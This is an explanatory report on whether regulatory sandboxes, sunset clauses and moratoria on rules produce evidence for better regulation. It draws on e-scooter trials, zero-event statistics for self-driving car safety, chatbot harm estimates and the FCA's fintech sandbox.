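# Do regulatory sandboxes, sunset clauses and moratoria produce the learning they promise?

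## What a learning period is and how to tell whether it worked

A learning period is a fixed time in which a government relaxes, suspends or bars rules for a new technology so that it can gather evidence for later rules. Governments have used learning periods for financial products, drones, self-driving cars, private spaceflight and internet commerce, and some legislators now want one for artificial intelligence (AI). The public accepts weaker or later rules for some years and expects better ones in return. Past learning periods provide evidence on whether those better rules arrive.

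In England, for example, the government opened rental e-scooter trials in July 2020 and meant to close them in November 2021. It has since extended them five times, to May 2028, according to the Department for Transport's *Rental e-scooter trials* (2025). Riders made six million journeys in the second phase of London's trial alone, yet Musa (2026), in *London’s e-scooter trial progresses as UK legislation remains pending*, found no firm timetable for a permanent law.

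### Relaxing a rule, barring a rule, stopping the activity

The e-scooter trials rely on a waiver, or exemption, which allows a named party to depart from a rule, usually with conditions and an end date. The Department for Transport exempted trial scooters from vehicle registration, type approval (the check that a vehicle model meets construction standards) and the motorcycle-helmet rule. It kept the insurance and driving licence requirements, capped the speed at 15.5 mph, and can revoke the orders that let an operator's vehicles run. Riding a privately owned scooter on a public road is still illegal.

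A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which selected firms offer a new product for a limited time under adapted rules or with guidance. Britain's financial regulator set up the first one, and energy regulators and others copied it. According to the OECD's *Regulatory Sandbox Toolkit* (2025), tests last from eight weeks to several years. Firms in a sandbox still have to observe safeguards, and a test that runs as planned gives them no right to sell the product afterwards. Many regulators also run an innovation office, which advises firms on new products but waives no rules. People often confuse the two, partly because firms in a sandbox also get a good deal of advice.

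A moratorium on regulation is a law that bars a government or agency from making or enforcing certain rules for a time, while the regulated activity goes on. It covers a whole industry, so nobody applies or is selected to take part. The US Congress has restricted federal rules on commercial human spaceflight in this way since 2004. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year bar on enforcing state laws aimed specifically at AI, which the R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025) describes. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*. The AI bar would also have preempted state law, meaning that federal law would have displaced it. A moratorium doesn't have to involve preemption, since the spaceflight one restrains a federal agency.

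A pause on an activity does the opposite, temporarily stopping the activity itself while people study its risks. The policy analyst Adam Thierer (2023), in *on pausing ai*, relayed the case that the AI scientists Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun had made against a six-month pause on AI development. Thierer (2025), in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, asked Congress for a moratorium on new AI rules. The two positions are consistent because both let AI development continue. A moratorium on rules lets people observe the technology in use, whereas a pause yields no new operating data, so people can learn only from laboratory work, older records or argument.

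Any of these measures can carry a sunset clause, a provision that ends a law or exemption on a set date unless the legislature renews it. It then matters which rule applies if nobody acts by that date (the default at expiry). If the e-scooter trials lapse, the ordinary prohibition returns and, as Musa notes, the rental firms have to leave the country, so the industry has a strong reason to press for a decision or, failing that, an extension. If a moratorium on regulation lapses, the agency gets its power back, but firms face no new rule until the agency has written one. That can take years, so an industry under a moratorium can often wait without losing much.

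### What supporters promise

The case for a learning period starts from the harm an early mistake can do. In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, the law scholars Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue that legislators who act fast get the details wrong, and that the errors last because firms reorganise around a statute and compliance work creates a group with an interest in keeping it. Their main example is a pair of AI bills in California and New York that based duties on the computing power used to train a model, as a stand-in for risk. The bills were aimed at only the very largest models, but Dickinson and Frazier say that many more models than the drafters intended have crossed the threshold or soon will. An older example is California's flammability rule for furniture fabric, which in effect became a national standard and spread flame-retardant chemicals whose harm to health people understood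 only later.

Thierer expects waiting to give new kinds of product time to develop, which matters most to small firms and open-source developers. It would also give policymakers time to find out which problems deserve a rule, "testing predictions and policies before advancing new rules". General law would still apply in the meantime, including consumer protection, civil rights law, product recalls and ordinary lawsuits.

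I would treat these two benefits very differently, and so should anyone judging a learning period.

A learning period provides breathing space from the day it takes effect, but it produces knowledge only if somebody collects and studies the evidence. Thierer does not name a body to do this in the filing. Dickinson and Frazier want legislators to fund evaluators, commission studies and revisit their choices, but they doubt that American legislators will. They raise this as an objection to AI statutes, but it also applies to learning periods, which need the same work from the same people. Their point about lasting errors applies to exemptions too, since firms build businesses around relaxed rules as readily as around strict ones.

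### The chain from activity to rule

For experience to end in a better rule, six things have to happen:

1. The activity takes place, in conditions reasonably close to ordinary use.
2. Someone records it, including the exposure: the miles, flights, customers or interactions without which a count of incidents cannot become a rate.
3. Operators send in incident reports, which are records of harms and near misses.
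4. Someone with the skill and the access analyses the material.
5. The government adopts a rule, or decides against one and gives its reasons.
6. The temporary measure ends, or the legislature renews it on the evidence.

Much of this depends on preparation. The OECD advises regulators to collect baseline data before a test begins, settle how firms will report complaints and safety incidents, and agree what kind of incident would stop the test. It also tells them not to open a sandbox until they know whether the law permits each way it could end. It suggests an independent evaluator for large or complex trials.

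London's e-scooter trial passes the early steps fairly well. Musa gives the share of trips that ended in serious injury as 0.001% in the first phase, 0.0004% in the first year of the second phase and 0.0007% in the year after. The last figure is a rise, although the article calls it a further fall. At roughly two million trips a year, the last two rates amount to about eight serious injuries and then fourteen, which is too few to tell a trend from chance. Still, the city has data on both serious injuries and trips, and it has recorded no deaths involving a shared scooter.

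The problems arise in the later steps. The Department for Transport published a first national evaluation in December 2022 and expected a second to conclude in 2026. Its reasons for extending the trial include a slow start during the pandemic, time to reflect on what further evidence it might need and, for the latest extension, gaps in the evidence. Safety is among those gaps five years into the trial, although it was an obvious thing to study. The department may well need more data, but it has not said how much would be enough, so it could justify a sixth extension as easily as the fifth.

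Singapore's health ministry completed the sequence with telemedicine, according to the *Regulators’ Experimentation Toolkit*, a Canadian government guide from the Centre for Regulatory Innovation. The ministry lifted the prohibitions that blocked the trial, trained physicians, compared the trial services with traditional care, and used the findings to develop a new regulatory framework. The guide gives no patient numbers or outcomes, so the case is better evidence that a regulator can complete these steps than that the resulting rules were good.

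The OECD says that sandboxes rarely lead directly to new regulation and that they tend to change guidance and advice instead. The fifth step therefore has to count revised guidance and a reasoned refusal to act. Nearly every sandbox would fail a stricter standard, including some that taught the regulator a great deal.

### Four tests

Four tests help to find where a given learning period broke down, if it did.

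*New data.* The regulator should end up with new information about the technology, along with the exposure data needed to interpret it. *Regulatory experimentation as a tool to generate learning processes and govern innovation* (Bischoff, von der Leyen and colleagues, 2020) examined 26 regulatory experiments from several countries, 11 of which exempted participants from existing rules. All 11 aimed to promote innovation, and firms in all of them learned things that helped them innovate. Only one produced scientific knowledge. Nine influenced the preferences or goals of political actors, so the experiments did affect policymakers, but seldom through findings that an outsider could check.

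How much regulators learn from incident reporting depends on who has to report, what counts as an incident, how soon reports are due, and whether near misses are included. When reporting is voluntary, an absence of reports is hard to interpret, because it may mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody reported what did.

*Evaluation capacity* is the staff, money, methods, access and legal powers a regulator needs to judge a technology for itself. The existence of an evaluation is weak evidence of this capacity. Bischoff and colleagues found some form of evaluation in all 26 of their cases, but only four had hypotheses stated in advance and only three had control groups defined in advance. They could study only experiments with enough public documentation, so the ones they missed probably did worse. As a remedy, Dickinson and Frazier suggest giving statutes a sunrise clause, which delays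 the start until conditions such as agency expertise or agreed metrics are in place. Such a clause would suit learning periods too.

*A final decision that cites evidence.* The Centre for Regulatory Innovation does not call an exercise an experiment if it gathers support for a decision already made. It matters whether a different result would have led to a different decision. Outsiders can rarely tell this directly, but they can check whether the government said beforehand how it would act on each likely result, and whether its decision refers to what it found.

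### Permanent measures, and the right comparison

None of the four tests depends on whether the temporary measure ended. Suppose a regulator exempts small delivery drones from a rule, records several years of flights, and finds that the rule would have prevented no accidents. Making the exemption permanent is then the correct decision, and the learning period has worked. An exemption that continues because nobody examined it, or because firms now depend on it, looks the same from outside. An observer can distinguish the two cases only by the reasons for the decision and the evidence behind them.

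Two of the cases that Bischoff and colleagues studied show that whether a measure is kept or dropped reveals little about what was learned from the trial. Germany planned to test competitive tenders for renewable energy for three years, but moved them permanently into general law after two, under political pressure. Ontario cancelled its basic income experiment after a year because the government changed.

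Choosing what to compare the results with is harder. A regulator always learns something as time passes, from lawsuits, foreign experience, academic research and its ordinary dealings with firms, so an evaluation should count only what the learning period adds. Bischoff and colleagues point out that an evaluator cannot tell how much of a sandbox's success came from the exemption and how much from other things, such as more frequent conversation between the parties. If most of it came from conversation, an innovation office could have achieved much the same without waiving any rule.

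By this comparison, the e-scooter trials did better than their long delay suggests, because without them London would have had no lawful rental trips to count. A moratorium on regulation does less well, because the activity is usually legal already and would have produced much of the same experience anyway. A moratorium also prevents a government from finding out what happens when it tries a rule. In the same study, ten of the 15 experiments that tried out new regulatory options produced scientific knowledge, compared with one of the 11 that granted exemptions. The sample was never meant to be representative, and the 15 include several reforms that academics chose to study on their own initiative, so the gap may be due as much to who studied the measures as to the type of measure. Even so, a legislature that bars new rules in order to learn gives up a source of evidence and needs another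 to replace it.

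## How much a limited trial can show

A trial without accidents limits how dangerous a product is likely to be, but if the trial is small, the product could still be fairly dangerous. Suppose a regulator lets a firm fly delivery drones on a trial basis, and the first 1,000 flights end without a crash. A drone that crashes on average once in 400 flights would still have about an 8% chance of completing 1,000 flights without a crash, and few people would want a delivery service with that crash rate flying over them.

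### The rule of three

Surgeons face the same problem when a new operation has had no complications so far. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged them to use the "rule of three", which the statistician Hanley had published in 1983. After n trials with no event, the upper 95% limit on the chance of the event is about 3/n.

The derivation is short. Let p be the chance of the event in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no event in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record becomes a 5% fluke:

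(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Eypasch and colleagues recommend the formula for n above 30. At n = 30 it gives 10%, compared with an exact value of 9.5%.

For the drones, the upper limit is three crashes per 1,000 flights. London's rental e-scooters have a far better record, with no recorded deaths in six million journeys during the trial's second phase. Their upper limit is still one death per two million journeys. Riders make roughly two million journeys a year, so the record cannot rule out a death every year.

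The rule assumes that trials are independent and that the probability of the event stays the same throughout. Copies of one program share its faults, so 1,000 flights along one calm route test less than 1,000 flights in mixed weather. The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed the event if it had happened.

### 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing three by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which a fleet would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no deadlier than human drivers. They calculated that this would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. At the time, Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles without a death. By the rule of three, that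 record could not rule out a death rate 200 times the human one.

"Driving to Safety", a 2016 RAND study, concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving before release. Fleets have become much larger since then. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. But it drove them in cities where it runs a taxi service, so most of this evidence came too late to inform the decision to put the cars into service.

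The required distance also depends on which year's death rate is used for comparison. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the American traffic death rate has ranged from about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. Using 1.4 instead of 1.1 cuts the required distance by about a fifth, to 214 million miles.

The 275-million-mile figure also applies only if nobody dies. If the test plan allows for one death, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 and the distance rises to 435 million miles. With two deaths it is 578 million. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that the plan has to allow for these deaths beforehand, in a discussion of ISO 21448, an international safety standard that uses the zero-event formula as a stopping rule. A tester who sees a hazardous event partway through cannot just extend the test. A car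 exactly as deadly as the benchmark has a 5% chance of passing the 275-million-mile test. If the tester extends the test to 435 million miles after a first death, that chance rises to about 7.6%, and each further extension raises it again. This matters for public trials because governments extend them quite casually.

Measuring a rate, or showing that one rate is lower than another, takes far more driving. Kalra and Paddock worked out these distances at 95% confidence:

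| What the miles have to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no events | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Estimating a death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, and safe cars have to be driven billions of miles before that many occur. When comparing two death rates, halving the difference between them roughly quadruples the miles needed to detect it. Detecting a 5% improvement, rather than a 20% one, would take 215 billion miles.

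Large differences are much easier to establish. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million Waymo miles, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Over that many miles, a gap this large is easy to detect. A modest trial can therefore answer some questions about frequent harms and large differences, but it will not settle whether a product is slightly safer or how often it causes deaths.

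### Missing reports and missing miles

If operators report only a fraction r of events, the upper limit after a trial with no reports is 3/(r × n). Suppose drone operators report one near miss in ten. Then 1,000 flights without a reported near miss put the limit at 3 in 100, the same as 100 flights with full reporting. The regulator may not realize this and put the limit at 3 in 1,000.

Under-reporting also distorts comparisons, and the direction depends on whose reports are missing. Waymo cites a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes on American roads are not reported to the police. If a regulator has reports of 100 injury crashes by human drivers and 100 by a robotaxi fleet over the same distance, the true human figure at that rate is about 147. A fleet that reports every crash had 32% fewer than the humans, while a fleet that reports only half had 200, or 36% more. The regulator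 cannot tell from the reports which is the case.

Reports can cover every failure and still leave out details that an assessor needs. A safety monitor in a self-driving car can fail by braking unnecessarily or by not braking when it should, and a log that records only "failure" doesn't show which one happened. Salako and Muhammad (2026) showed in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that an assessor using such logs can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to be cautious.

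Without exposure figures such as miles driven, a comparison between firms can make the safer one look more dangerous. A firm with 40 incidents over eight million miles has four times as many incidents as a firm with 10 over one million, but half the incident rate. Outsiders often have to guess the mileage. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) matched 648 federal crash reports to mileage inferred from Waymo's published milestones. The plausible range of 100 to 130 million miles left the crash rate uncertain by about 30%.

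For most AI products the denominator is much vaguer. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) estimated that the number of conversations in which chatbots in the United States encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. Conversations in which users sought support on the subject tripled, from 4 million to 12 million. By these estimates, harm per conversation fell by almost half while total harm grew, so anyone counting only bad outcomes would have concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous to use. I wouldn't rely heavily on the exact figures, because they extend OpenAI's numbers for its own products to every other chatbot. Mengesha and colleagues gave only a 59% weight to the conclusion that use was growing while the harm rate fell.

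### Who takes part

A larger trial does not help if the participants are unlike everyone else. In a sandbox as the Centre for Regulatory Innovation defines it, firms propose tests and the regulator approves them. A firm applies if the regulatory relief is worth the paperwork, and the regulator has reason to favour applicants who look competent because it will share the blame for an accident.

Firms that already comply do not need a waiver, so they stay out of the sandbox. Firms that deny the rules cover them also stay out, because applying for a waiver would concede that the rules do. This second group may well include the firms the regulator most needs to know about.

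If an industry has 100 firms of equal size, and 20 careful ones harm one customer in 1,000 while the other 80 harm five, the industry average is 4.2 per 1,000. A sandbox that admits only careful firms will measure a rate of 1 per 1,000. Including ten times as many customers will make the regulator more confident in that rate, but it will still be less than a quarter of the industry average. Selection can also make the measured rate too high, if the rules mostly obstruct unusual and risky products and the makers of those products are the ones who apply.

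A trial's conditions also limit what its results can show. London's trial covers speed-capped rental scooters with licensed riders, so it provides little evidence of what would happen if Parliament legalised privately owned ones. Waymo notes that its current cities get no appreciable snow. Published research is limited in a similar way, since studies of crash rates need operators' mileage and, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out, can cover only the operators that publish it.

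### When the product changes

These calculations all assume that the product does not change. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contribution to a mailing list for safety engineers, defended the RAND conclusion as a best case, arguing that if the claim fails for a product that stays the same, it will also fail for one that changes. He also objected that nobody puts a car on the road knowing only how far it has driven.

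Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, redid the calculation for an assessor who starts with some knowledge. Suppose design evidence makes the assessor 90% confident that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers. For the remaining 10%, the method assumes the worst case, a car exactly as deadly as human drivers, because that takes the most driving to detect. The starting odds are 9 to 1, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1, so the odds only have to roughly double, which takes 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence has odds of 1 to 9, which must rise 171-fold, and needs 476 million miles. The same trial without a death can therefore be long enough for one assessor and far too short for the other, depending on the engineering evidence each had before it began.

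Then the firm updates the software. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the 69 million miles carry over in full. At 99% certainty, the new version needs about 19 million more miles without a death. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed. The new version can need more miles than the old one because the assessor had strong evidence about the old version's design, but has only a belief that the new one is probably no worse.

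Frequent software updates limit how much a trial can show about any one version. The 648 crash reports spanned three main software versions in eleven months, over an estimated 116 million miles. If each version drove a third of that distance with no deaths, the data could rule out only death rates above about seven times the human rate. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raised the same problem about Waymo's record in an interview with Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) goes further and says that data from earlier versions of machine-learning software probably cannot support claims about a new one, because nobody can explain the models well enough.

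Throwing away all the old evidence seems too strict. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) criticise reusing old data either in full or not at all. In their example, the software stays the same, the season changes from winter to summer, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Under those conditions, 1,000 winter driving scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones, so the old evidence loses most of its weight even though the change is mild. They leave software updates to future work.

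### What a small trial can find

Small trials are much better at showing that something can happen than at showing how often it does. The rule of three also implies that a trial of n uses has a 95% chance of exposing a failure that occurs in 3/n of uses. Three hundred flights, for example, will probably reveal a fault that affects one flight in 100.

Some problems appear immediately, without millions of miles of driving. If the law requires the driver to exchange insurance details after a collision, an empty car cannot comply. Missing definitions also appear when someone first tries to apply a rule. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, which Waymo puts at 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A rule that held robotaxis to "the human crash rate" would be far stricter if it meant the first figure than if it meant the second,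 and a trial gives the regulator a chance to notice this before the rule binds anyone.

Waymo's freeway service, a commercial operation and not a trial, shows that a regulator can identify an unforeseen defect without a crash rate. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, in a comparison that covers surface streets. Sataua describes how three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on a California freeway on November 5, 2026. Waymo says the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so a count of crashes would not include them. Six days later the state's motor vehicle department barred its driverless cars from freeways, citing these entries and a separate incident in which a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles. Similar failures in May had already led to a restriction and to fixes that evidently did not work.

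Once a regulator knows about a failure, a small trial can also test the repair. If a car meets 60 staged road closures and enters none, the rule of three puts its failure rate per closure below 5%, with 95% confidence. If it enters none of 300, the rate is below 1%. Measuring failures per closure rather than per mile makes this test far more practical than waiting for another 100 million miles, but the result is reliable only to the extent that staged closures resemble real ones.

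Discovering a problem in a trial still gives almost no idea of how often it happens. One crash in 1,000 drone flights is compatible with a true rate of between 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 180. A small trial that finds no problems also provides little reassurance about rare disasters, because it would usually miss them.

### When a trial is worth its cost

The value of information from a trial is how much better a decision turns out, on average, when the decision-maker sees the result first. If every possible result would lead to the same decision, the value is zero.

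Suppose a product has a 70% chance of being safe and a 30% chance of being dangerous. Permitting it gains society 10 units if it is safe and loses 40 if it is dangerous, while banning it gains nothing. On present knowledge, the expected value of permitting it is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5, so the regulator should ban the product. Suppose also that the dangerous version harms someone once in 1,000 uses and the safe version never does.

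If the product is dangerous, a trial of 100 uses would expose the danger only about 10% of the time. A clean result lowers the chance of danger from 30% to 28%, and permitting the product would still do more harm than good on average. The regulator would ban the product whatever the trial found, so the trial is worthless, as is any trial of fewer than about 540 uses. A trial of 3,000 uses would expose the danger 95% of the time, and the regulator could permit the product after a clean result. The average gain would then be 6.4 units, compared with 7 if the regulator knew for certain whether the product was dangerous. The regulator has to subtract staff time, delay and any harm to the people in the trial from the 6.4 units.

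Small trials are more useful when the regulator already leans towards permission, because a single harmful event can change its decision, whereas a regulator inclined to ban needs a long clean record. If the product has a 95% chance of being safe, for example, the regulator would permit it without a trial. A clean trial of 100 uses would not change that decision, but one harmful event would, so the trial has some value, though only about 0.2 units.

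The 95% limit is a poor number to use in such a calculation. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that limits chosen for caution can lead to bad decisions, and recommend using all the available information and the full range of uncertainty. A regulator that treated the 3/n limit as the actual risk would reject nearly every new product after a small trial, including the safe ones.

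A trial is also more useful if someone is free to act on the result. In a sandbox, the regulator can stop a test or refuse a permanent licence. Under a moratorium on regulation, the agency cannot write a rule in response to bad results, so its evidence has little value for rulemaking until the moratorium expires or the legislature changes it.

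## Admission and supervised testing: fintech sandboxes

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how British financial firms treat their customers, opened the first regulatory sandbox in June 2016. Its November 2015 proposal listed four benefits: a faster and perhaps cheaper route to market, easier access to finance, more products tested, and better safeguards for consumers. The list did not include better rules. By 2026, the FCA was also presenting the sandbox as a way to try out policy and gather evidence on how its rules work in practice (*What we’re learning from firms engaging with our innovation services*, 2026).

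### From application to exit

The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) lists five criteria for admission. A firm must carry out or support financial business in the UK, have a genuinely innovative product, identify a benefit to consumers, need a sandbox test and be ready to begin one. Under the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria*, a firm has a stronger case for needing a test if its product does not easily fit the existing rules, or if full authorisation would cost too much for a short trial. Its case is weaker if it has a large compliance staff, or a dedicated FCA supervisor who could answer its question.

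FCA staff take two or three weeks to decide whether an application deserves a full assessment, according to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*. A firm that is rejected at this stage gets no detailed feedback and cannot appeal. A panel of senior staff considers the remaining applications, which takes another eight to twelve weeks.

An accepted firm gets a case officer and about four weeks to prepare the test. Most start-ups also need restricted authorisation, a licence that covers only the activities and volumes in the test plan. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox* page lists further tools. The FCA can waive or modify one of its own rules for the test, but it cannot waive national or international law. It can also tell a firm how it would interpret a rule in that firm's case. If neither is enough, it can issue a letter promising not to take disciplinary action over the test, though the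 letter does not change the firm's liability to its customers.

In the first year the FCA used restricted authorisation more than any other tool, so the scheme worked more by issuing small licences than by suspending rules. Firms still had to meet the conditions for authorisation, and start-ups that wanted to act as insurers often could not. Their remaining option was to become intermediaries and find an established insurer to carry the risk.

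Tests normally last about six months and involve a limited number of customers. Within three months of finishing, the firm sends the FCA a final report on the results. If the test went well, the firm can apply to have the limits on its licence removed. The default at expiry is fairly strict, because a firm that does nothing is left with a licence that covers only the finished test.

Every firm also needs an exit plan so that it can close the test at any point with as little harm to customers as possible. The FCA adds safeguards to suit the product. Firms that sent money abroad through digital currencies often had to guarantee full refunds if funds went missing. One firm promised to sell customers' homes within 90 days or else lend them 95% of the value interest-free, and the FCA made it hold extra capital in case it had to make those loans. Another firm sent customers automated financial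 advice but told them not to act on it until a second message confirmed that a qualified adviser had checked it.

### What the first tests found

Some tests produced information that would have been hard to get without real customers. One firm converted sterling into a digital currency and then into South African rand. Every transfer took less than an hour, the fastest took about two minutes, and the rates beat the best alternative by 5% to 50%. The FCA also learned from this and similar tests what could spoil such a service, including swings in the digital currency's value, uncertain timing, transaction fees and a shortage of exchanges.

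In another test, a large firm and a technology company offered customers a tool that looked for money they could afford to save. Those customers saved at a significantly higher rate than a comparable control group. This is the only control group the FCA mentions in its account of the first year.

The FCA already knew that banks were turning away certain kinds of customer, and the sandbox also let it follow individual cases. Banks refused accounts to a number of the firms, apparently because of their type of business, and the same bank did not always apply its criteria consistently. As a result, some firms could not run their tests as planned.

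The FCA wrote in 2017 that it would use what it learned in supervision and policymaking, but it named no rule it had changed as a result. Its indicators of success mostly measured how many firms finished their tests, raised money or went on to launch. For consumers, it reported that every test had followed the standard safeguards. None of the indicators counted customers, complaints or losses, so outsiders could not work out how often the tested products caused harm.

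### Who gets in

The FCA received 146 applications for the first two rounds, or cohorts. It reported in 2017 that it had accepted 50 firms, of which 41 had tested their products or were still testing them. The other nine never began, in some cases because they could not find a partner they needed. In a later reply to a freedom of information request, the FCA's *Information on number of sandbox applications received from 2021-2025* (2026), the number accepted is 55. The reply gives these figures for the scheme's first ten years:

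| Period | Applications | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohorts 1 and 2 (2016 to early 2017) | 146 | 55 | 38% |
| Cohorts 3 to 7 (2017 to 2021) | 355 | 111 | 31% |
| After the cohorts ended, to December 2022 | 77 | 2 | 3% |
| Year to March 2024 | 43 | 4 | 9% |
| Year to March 2025 | 52 | 16 | 31% |
| Year to March 2026 | 142 | 14 | 10% |

The FCA has admitted a little over 200 firms in ten years. Applications nearly tripled in the last of those years, but the number accepted barely changed. According to the FCA's *Theme 4*, the most common reasons for refusal were that the firm did not need the support (59%) and that the product was not genuinely innovative (58%).

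The FCA's *Innovation Insights* reports that 87% of the firms that applied to the sandbox or the FCA's advice desk in 2025 were start-ups with fewer than ten employees. The FCA has said that it wants more established firms, but its test of need favours firms without a compliance department. It also often turns away products that have become conventional, such as peer-to-peer lending and buy now, pay later. That is sensible in a scheme for novel products, but it means that the FCA sees a product in the sandbox while few people are using it, and has to find out in some other way about problems that appear only when millions do.

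### How the firms fared

In the first cohort, 75% of firms completed their tests. About 90% of those were moving towards a wider launch, and at least 40% had received investment during or after the test. In November 2026 the FCA reported a preliminary finding that around 71% of all the firms that had taken part were still active that September. It gave no comparison group. The 71% also covers both firms that left the sandbox in 2017 and firms that have only just been through it, so it is not a survival rate over any particular period.

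Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, did use a comparison group. They began with the 111 companies in the first five cohorts and matched each one that had usable records with a company from outside the sandbox, chosen at random from high-growth start-ups of the same industry and founding year. This gave them 46 pairs with annual accounts and 38 pairs with fundraising records. Leaving out the details, they then estimated

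outcome = a + b × (ever admitted) + c × (after entry) + controls

Here b measures how sandbox firms differ from their matches, and c measures how they change after they enter. If the sandbox only attracts or selects better firms, b will be positive and c will be zero. If taking part helps them, c will be positive.

Sandbox firms had 22 employees on average, compared with 11 for matched firms, and they raised money in 17% of quarters, compared with 13%. But Hellmann and colleagues found no significant improvement in size or fundraising after firms entered the sandbox. Sandbox firms raised money in 20% of quarters before entry and in 16% afterwards.

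The sample is too small to show that taking part made no difference. For the chance of raising money in a given quarter, the estimate of c is a fall of 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about eight points to a rise of nearly six. A rise of six points would be a substantial benefit for firms that had been raising money in one quarter out of five.

Giulio Cornelli and colleagues, some of them economists at the Bank for International Settlements, studied the same sandbox and reached a more favourable view. In an early version of their paper, which Hellmann and colleagues quote, they linked entry to a higher chance of raising funds and to about a 15% increase in the average amount raised. The two teams specified their models differently, which may explain part of the difference in their results. In *Regulatory Sandboxes*, the law professor Allen (2025) discusses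 the published 2024 version, in which the team also examines survival and patents and concludes that the sandbox helps young firms raise capital and innovate. She points out that the team could not rule out a simpler explanation, that investors treat admission as a stamp of approval. The team also did not claim that sandboxes leave the public better off, since they cost public money and raising capital for start-ups is only one of several aims.

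Even a large and certain effect on funding, survival or patents would show very little about what the regulator learned. Firms could have raised just as much money if FCA staff had never read their final reports, because investors would still have seen the FCA's approval. The regulator might also learn more from a product that failed badly in testing than from any of the successes, yet that product would count as a failure on all three measures.

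Hellmann and colleagues also looked at firms outside the sandbox, which a change in the regulator's thinking might affect. When a company entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in the same industry two and three quarters later, and more of them raised money four quarters later. They suggest imitation as one possible explanation. An early crowdfunding platform had agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes, and later platforms could expect the same answer. If so, other firms learned something useful about what the regulator would accept, but the regulator did not necessarily learn whether the quizzes protected anyone.

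The pattern itself is also uncertain. Hellmann and colleagues tested nine timings for each of the two outcomes, making 18 tests in all. Chance alone would produce about two results significant at the 10% level. They found three, although one was significant at the 1% level.

### Advice without a live test

Most questions that came up in sandbox tests could have been resolved without testing on live customers, according to a 2019 report by the UN Secretary-General's special advocate for inclusive finance and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. The report, which Allen discusses, recommended innovation offices as a cheaper way to get similar results. Almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed for it had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox would take.

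Sandboxes are costly to run because a case officer has to understand each firm's business, design safeguards for it and watch the firm for months. Firms get little out of a sandbox that skimps on this work. Allen infers that the case officer's advice is worth more to them than the relaxed rules, and that the regulator probably does much of its learning in the same conversations.

The FCA runs an innovation office, now called Innovation Pathways, alongside the sandbox. By the end of 2023 the office had accepted 735 of 2,000 applications, compared with the sandbox's 172 of 629, according to the FCA's *10 Year Anniversary*. Firms typically ask whether a payment app needs a licence, or where general guidance ends and regulated advice begins. An Australian company, moneyGPS, asked whether its financial guidance product would need permission in the UK. The FCA's informal answer helped the company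 decide, without any test customers, to sell through partners. Such answers are not binding. Firms follow them at their own risk, and the FCA reserves the right to change its mind.

Evidence from other countries is similar. The World Bank's *Four years and counting* summarises a review of 73 fintech sandboxes in 57 countries. Some policymakers told its researchers that innovation offices had supported many more firms than sandboxes and start-up accelerators combined. The evidence that sandboxes help firms enter the market was mixed. The World Bank still values sandboxes as a source of evidence where rules are unclear or missing. It warns that the number of firms admitted, a measure many sandboxes use, is a poor guide to what they achieve.

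Administrative work can grow quickly when tests cross borders. In October 2020 the Global Financial Innovation Network, a group of financial regulators, invited firms to apply for trials in several countries at once. Each firm had to meet the eligibility criteria of every country it chose. Of 38 applicants, nine passed the assessment and two reached live testing. The network had not run a second round when Allen wrote.

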